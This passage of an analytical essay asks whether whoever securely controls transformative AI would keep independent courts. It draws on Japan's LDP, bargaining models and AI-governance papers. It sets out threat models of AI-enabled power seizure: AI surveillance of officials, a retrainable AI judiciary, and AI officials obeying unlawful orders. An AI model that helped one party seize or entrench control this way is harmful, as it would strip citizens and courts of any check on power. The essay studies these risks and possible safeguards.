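In the worked example, a ruling party with a 95 percent chance of governing had to value the courts' protection at about 21 times what it gave up by keeping them independent. At 99.9 percent, the ratio would be about 1,100. A ruler who expected to be killed after losing power might value protection that highly. But the game also assumes that rivals would show the same restraint, and a rival who had just seized command of the AI would have little reason to.

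A longer time horizon makes a secure ruler harder to deter from attacking the courts. For a party certain to win forever, control of the courts was worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, but it would be worth 100 at 0.99, so the party would have to lose more from an attack to be deterred. Human dictators eventually die, but 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a leader's values permanently. A controller with that prospect might plan very far ahead.

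### Promises without courts

The LDP could make believable promises without independent courts because its leaders had a long-term income to protect. A secure controller would need to make fewer promises, since AI could provide much of the labor and force that rulers now have to buy. The controller would also have less to lose by breaking them.

AI might still help a controller bind itself to promises it wanted to make. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes AI agents as possible commitment devices, tools that bind their owner to a course of action. For example, a company might build a plant only if the controller installed an AI system that would automatically pay the company compensation if the controller seized the plant. This would work only if the company could inspect the system and the controller could not switch it off.

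A device that met both requirements would limit the controller much as an independent judge does. AI could therefore replace the judge, but the controller would still have to give up some power to be believed. A device that the controller could rewrite at will would be no more reassuring than a judge whom the controller could replace at any time.

### Monitoring officials without lawsuits

Lawsuits would be less useful for alerting a controller to misconduct by officials if it could inspect every official itself. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI greatly reduces the money and labor needed for mass surveillance. A controller could use the same tools on its officials.

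*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how this could work in the United States, where one president nominally directs nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein thinks practical difficulties have limited presidents' control more than the Constitution has. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, set up under Donald Trump, used an AI model to classify employees' replies to an email about their future in government. Rozenshtein argues that similar tools could read every memo and message.

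A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could also check each decision against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never considered. The president could review a small sample of these checks from time to time to keep the model accurate. LDP members did something similar themselves when they took up voters' complaints against officials.

If such systems worked, a controller would have less need for courts to report on its officials, though it might still want the courts' reports if it didn't trust its AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials would not build independent power bases or challenge authority, but only if someone successfully controlled them. A controller that relied on AI to report on other AI might miss a fault that both shared. Human judges who heard citizens' complaints would give it a separate source of information.

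This would be a reason to protect judges from AI officials, but not from the controller. A controller could let courts correct a tax system that overcharged people and still forbid the courts to examine the controller's own orders.

### From careers to training

The LDP's influence over judges was slow because it worked through their careers and their anticipation of how the party would react. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might one day make judicial decisions, and AI judges would have no careers to worry about. If one model served all of a country's courts, whoever trained it could change how every court ruled at once. No judge would resist as Fukushima did when he ruled against the government despite the risk to his career, unless the trainers had built in that kind of resistance or failed to remove it.

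AI judges would also be easier to test than human ones. An auditor could give an AI judge the same case twice, once with a supporter of the ruler as the defendant and once with an opponent, whereas nobody could rerun Fukushima's career to see where he would have worked after ruling for the government. A controller could use such tests to check for disloyalty, and outsiders could use them to detect bias if they had access to the model in use.

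Human judges might remain in office and still lose their power, because courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons why American officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders. Officials have their own moral and political commitments, the law protects them from dismissal for refusing, and a later administration might prosecute them for obeying. AI officials would by default have none of these reasons and would probably obey the president.

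Officials' fear of prosecution under a later government also depends on how likely such a government is. A secure controller is unlikely to be replaced, so its officials, even human ones, would have little reason to fear prosecution for ignoring court rulings. The controller could then let judges rule freely and have its officials ignore any ruling it disliked, so it would have less reason to interfere with judges than the LDP had.

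AI may also act too quickly for courts to intervene. In the Naganuma case, Fukushima could order a halt to construction because a missile base takes a long time to build. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could finish an unlawful act before anyone reached a judge, leaving victims to seek damages.

Engineers might be able to design government AI to obey court orders automatically. Such a design would make courts stronger than they have ever been in Japan, where the government could openly disregard a high court's opinion on its airlifts in Iraq. A judge's secure tenure would then matter less than who could change the design.

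### Factions, surprises and successors

The LDP had fifteen prime ministers between 1955 and 1993, and its factions competed constantly for the post. A prime minister who used the courts for personal ends could expect another LDP politician to control the same courts within a few years. A single controller who expected to rule for life would not have that worry.

The party's factions also brought about its defeat in 1993, which Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe as a surprise. A controller could be surprised too, but its rivals might have less chance to benefit. Ichiro Ozawa could split the LDP because Diet members had their own votes. If an AI army obeyed one person, a disappointed deputy would have no comparable power to take with them when they left.

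If several people shared command, each might fear the others, as Jacob Zuma had reason to fear Thabo Mbeki within South Africa's ANC. In the worked example, a member of the ruling group who saw a two-thirds chance of keeping influence would value independent courts, because that chance is below the limit of about 72 percent. But the calculation assumes that members who lose influence could later regain it. If the group could exclude someone permanently, the others would have no reason to keep their bargain with that person.

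Such a group would also need courts with authority over the AI. A ruling that one member had broken an agreement would be useless if the AI obeyed that member anyway. The members might divide control so that the AI acted only with several people's consent, and give a court the power to settle disputes between them. This court could be independent of each member while offering nothing to people outside the group.

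A single ruler who wants to protect family and friends after death may also prefer judges whom the next ruler can't direct. This is the best self-interested reason for a controller to accept limits, because death is more certain than any election defeat. However, a successor who inherited command of the AI could abolish those limits. A ruler who trusted the AI to continue the same policies after death might prefer to rely on it instead of judges.

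### Honest courts with no power over the ruler

Japan suggests only that a secure controller of transformative AI may keep honest and efficient courts for ordinary disputes while denying them power over itself. Judges could decide contract, theft and divorce cases fairly, and perhaps correct minor officials, but they could not make the controller give up command of the AI, open the AI's training to inspection or hold an election that might remove the controller from power.

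Japan's tax cases and Singapore's commercial courts fit the first half of this prediction. Ramseyer describes a largely honest Japanese judiciary with a rarely used power to punish political opposition, which fits both halves.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They imagine a state in which AI reduces crime and petty corruption and improves public services, while citizens lose their influence over the government. Such a state could score well on many measures of good government, so the quality of its ordinary courts would be a poor guide to whether anyone could restrain its ruler.

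Ramseyer and Rasmusen call the political costs of managing Japan's judges "trivial", but the few political cases would matter much more under a secure controller. Japanese voters could vote the LDP out of office whatever the courts decided, and they did. If a controller had made elections ineffective, a court might be the only body left that could challenge it.

The prediction that ordinary courts would be efficient is the less certain half of the argument. The LDP wanted courts that supported economic growth because voters and business wanted growth. A controller whose economy ran mostly on AI would gain less from settling disputes between people. It might let those courts decay, although AI could also make good courts so cheap that neglecting them would save almost nothing.

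The other half could also be too pessimistic. 80,000 Hours points out that autocrats repress people partly to protect their own position, so a leader guaranteed to stay in power would lose that motive. In the worked example, c, the cost of independent courts to the ruler, might therefore fall along with the risk of defeat. A controller might let judges protect free speech because no speech could threaten it, as Popova's more secure Russian government put less pressure on judges than Ukraine's did. The guide adds that spite or fanaticism could still lead to repression. A controller that allowed such rulings out of indifference could also change its mind at any time.

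A controller might also think it wrong to rule without courts. Nelson Mandela accepted a major defeat in South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Ramseyer's theory cannot easily explain leaders with such convictions. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a person who took control reluctantly, perhaps to stop others from building unsafe AI, might want to improve the world. But moral commitment protects courts only while the ruler keeps it, and people willing to seize power may be less likely to have it.

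A controller's wish to appear legitimate would be a weaker protection for the courts. The controller might want people to consider its rule just, and openly attacking judges would harm that image. But to appear legitimate, it would only need people to believe the courts are independent, and AI propaganda could make that belief easier to maintain.

### Agreeing on limits before anyone has won

People competing to control transformative AI have a motive to support limits on power, but the eventual winner will no longer have that motive. 80,000 Hours argues that such limits benefit most people who are powerful today, because they could lose to a rival. This argument applies insurance theory to a single contest instead of a series of elections.

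Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of such a bargain. Two great powers each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, the winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each power values resources logarithmically, so going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. With even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, so a split of 5,000 each is far better for both.

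Under the same assumptions, a power with probability p of winning will accept any guarantee of at least 10,000^p.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Most the weaker side can get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 92 |

An equal split remains acceptable to both sides until the stronger side's chance of winning reaches about 92 percent. Some deal is still possible beyond that point, but the best share the weaker side can get falls quickly. If the two sides wait until the winner is nearly certain, the weaker side loses most of what it could have secured.

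The result depends heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. If each valued the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first, the gamble at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units, and neither would accept 5,000. Leaders who wanted total control more than a safe share would gamble too. Although Forethought does not extend the example beyond dividing resources, contenders could bargain in a similar way over limits on power, for example by agreeing that the winner would have to obey certain courts.

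Keeping a deal is also much harder than signing one. In the example, the winner can keep 5,000 units by honoring the agreement or take 10,000 by breaking it. Parties that alternate in office can punish each other for breaking a bargain when they next take power, but a permanently defeated rival never gets that chance. Forethought accepts that a power confident of winning would have a strong reason to break the deal, and that ordinary sanctions and damage to its reputation would not stop it.

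In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Promises made now might not hold because the gains from breaking them would grow with American power, so penalties that seem large today would become trivial. New leaders might also take office, or the current ones might want different things once they had overwhelming power. Both problems would apply to a contender who promised to respect the courts.

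They think promises backed by reputation are especially weak here. They also consider measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible. A rival might need only partial reassurance if it doubted that any country could gain a decisive advantage or expected such an advantage to be temporary. Contenders at home might accept imperfect guarantees from one another while the outcome was still uncertain.

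*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models relations between humans and AI, but its conclusion about timing also applies here. A commitment device is most likely to work if the weaker side helps create it while that side still has leverage. The terms will reflect each side's bargaining power at the time, so an early agreement may not be fair.

Forethought suggests that rival powers could jointly build AI systems to enforce an agreement between them, including against the powers that built the systems. Each side would have to verify that the systems worked as described, which might be very difficult. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that binding commitments by AI can also enable extortion and leave no way to correct a mistake in a crisis.

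Within one country, a comparable arrangement would divide control of government AI so that no leader could retrain it without the consent of a court or legislature. Politicians who might soon be in opposition would have reason to support such a rule, just as Mexico's weakening PRI had reason to give large legislative minorities access to the Supreme Court. The rule would have to be in place before any leader could retrain the systems alone, because after that a court order would take effect only if the leader allowed it.
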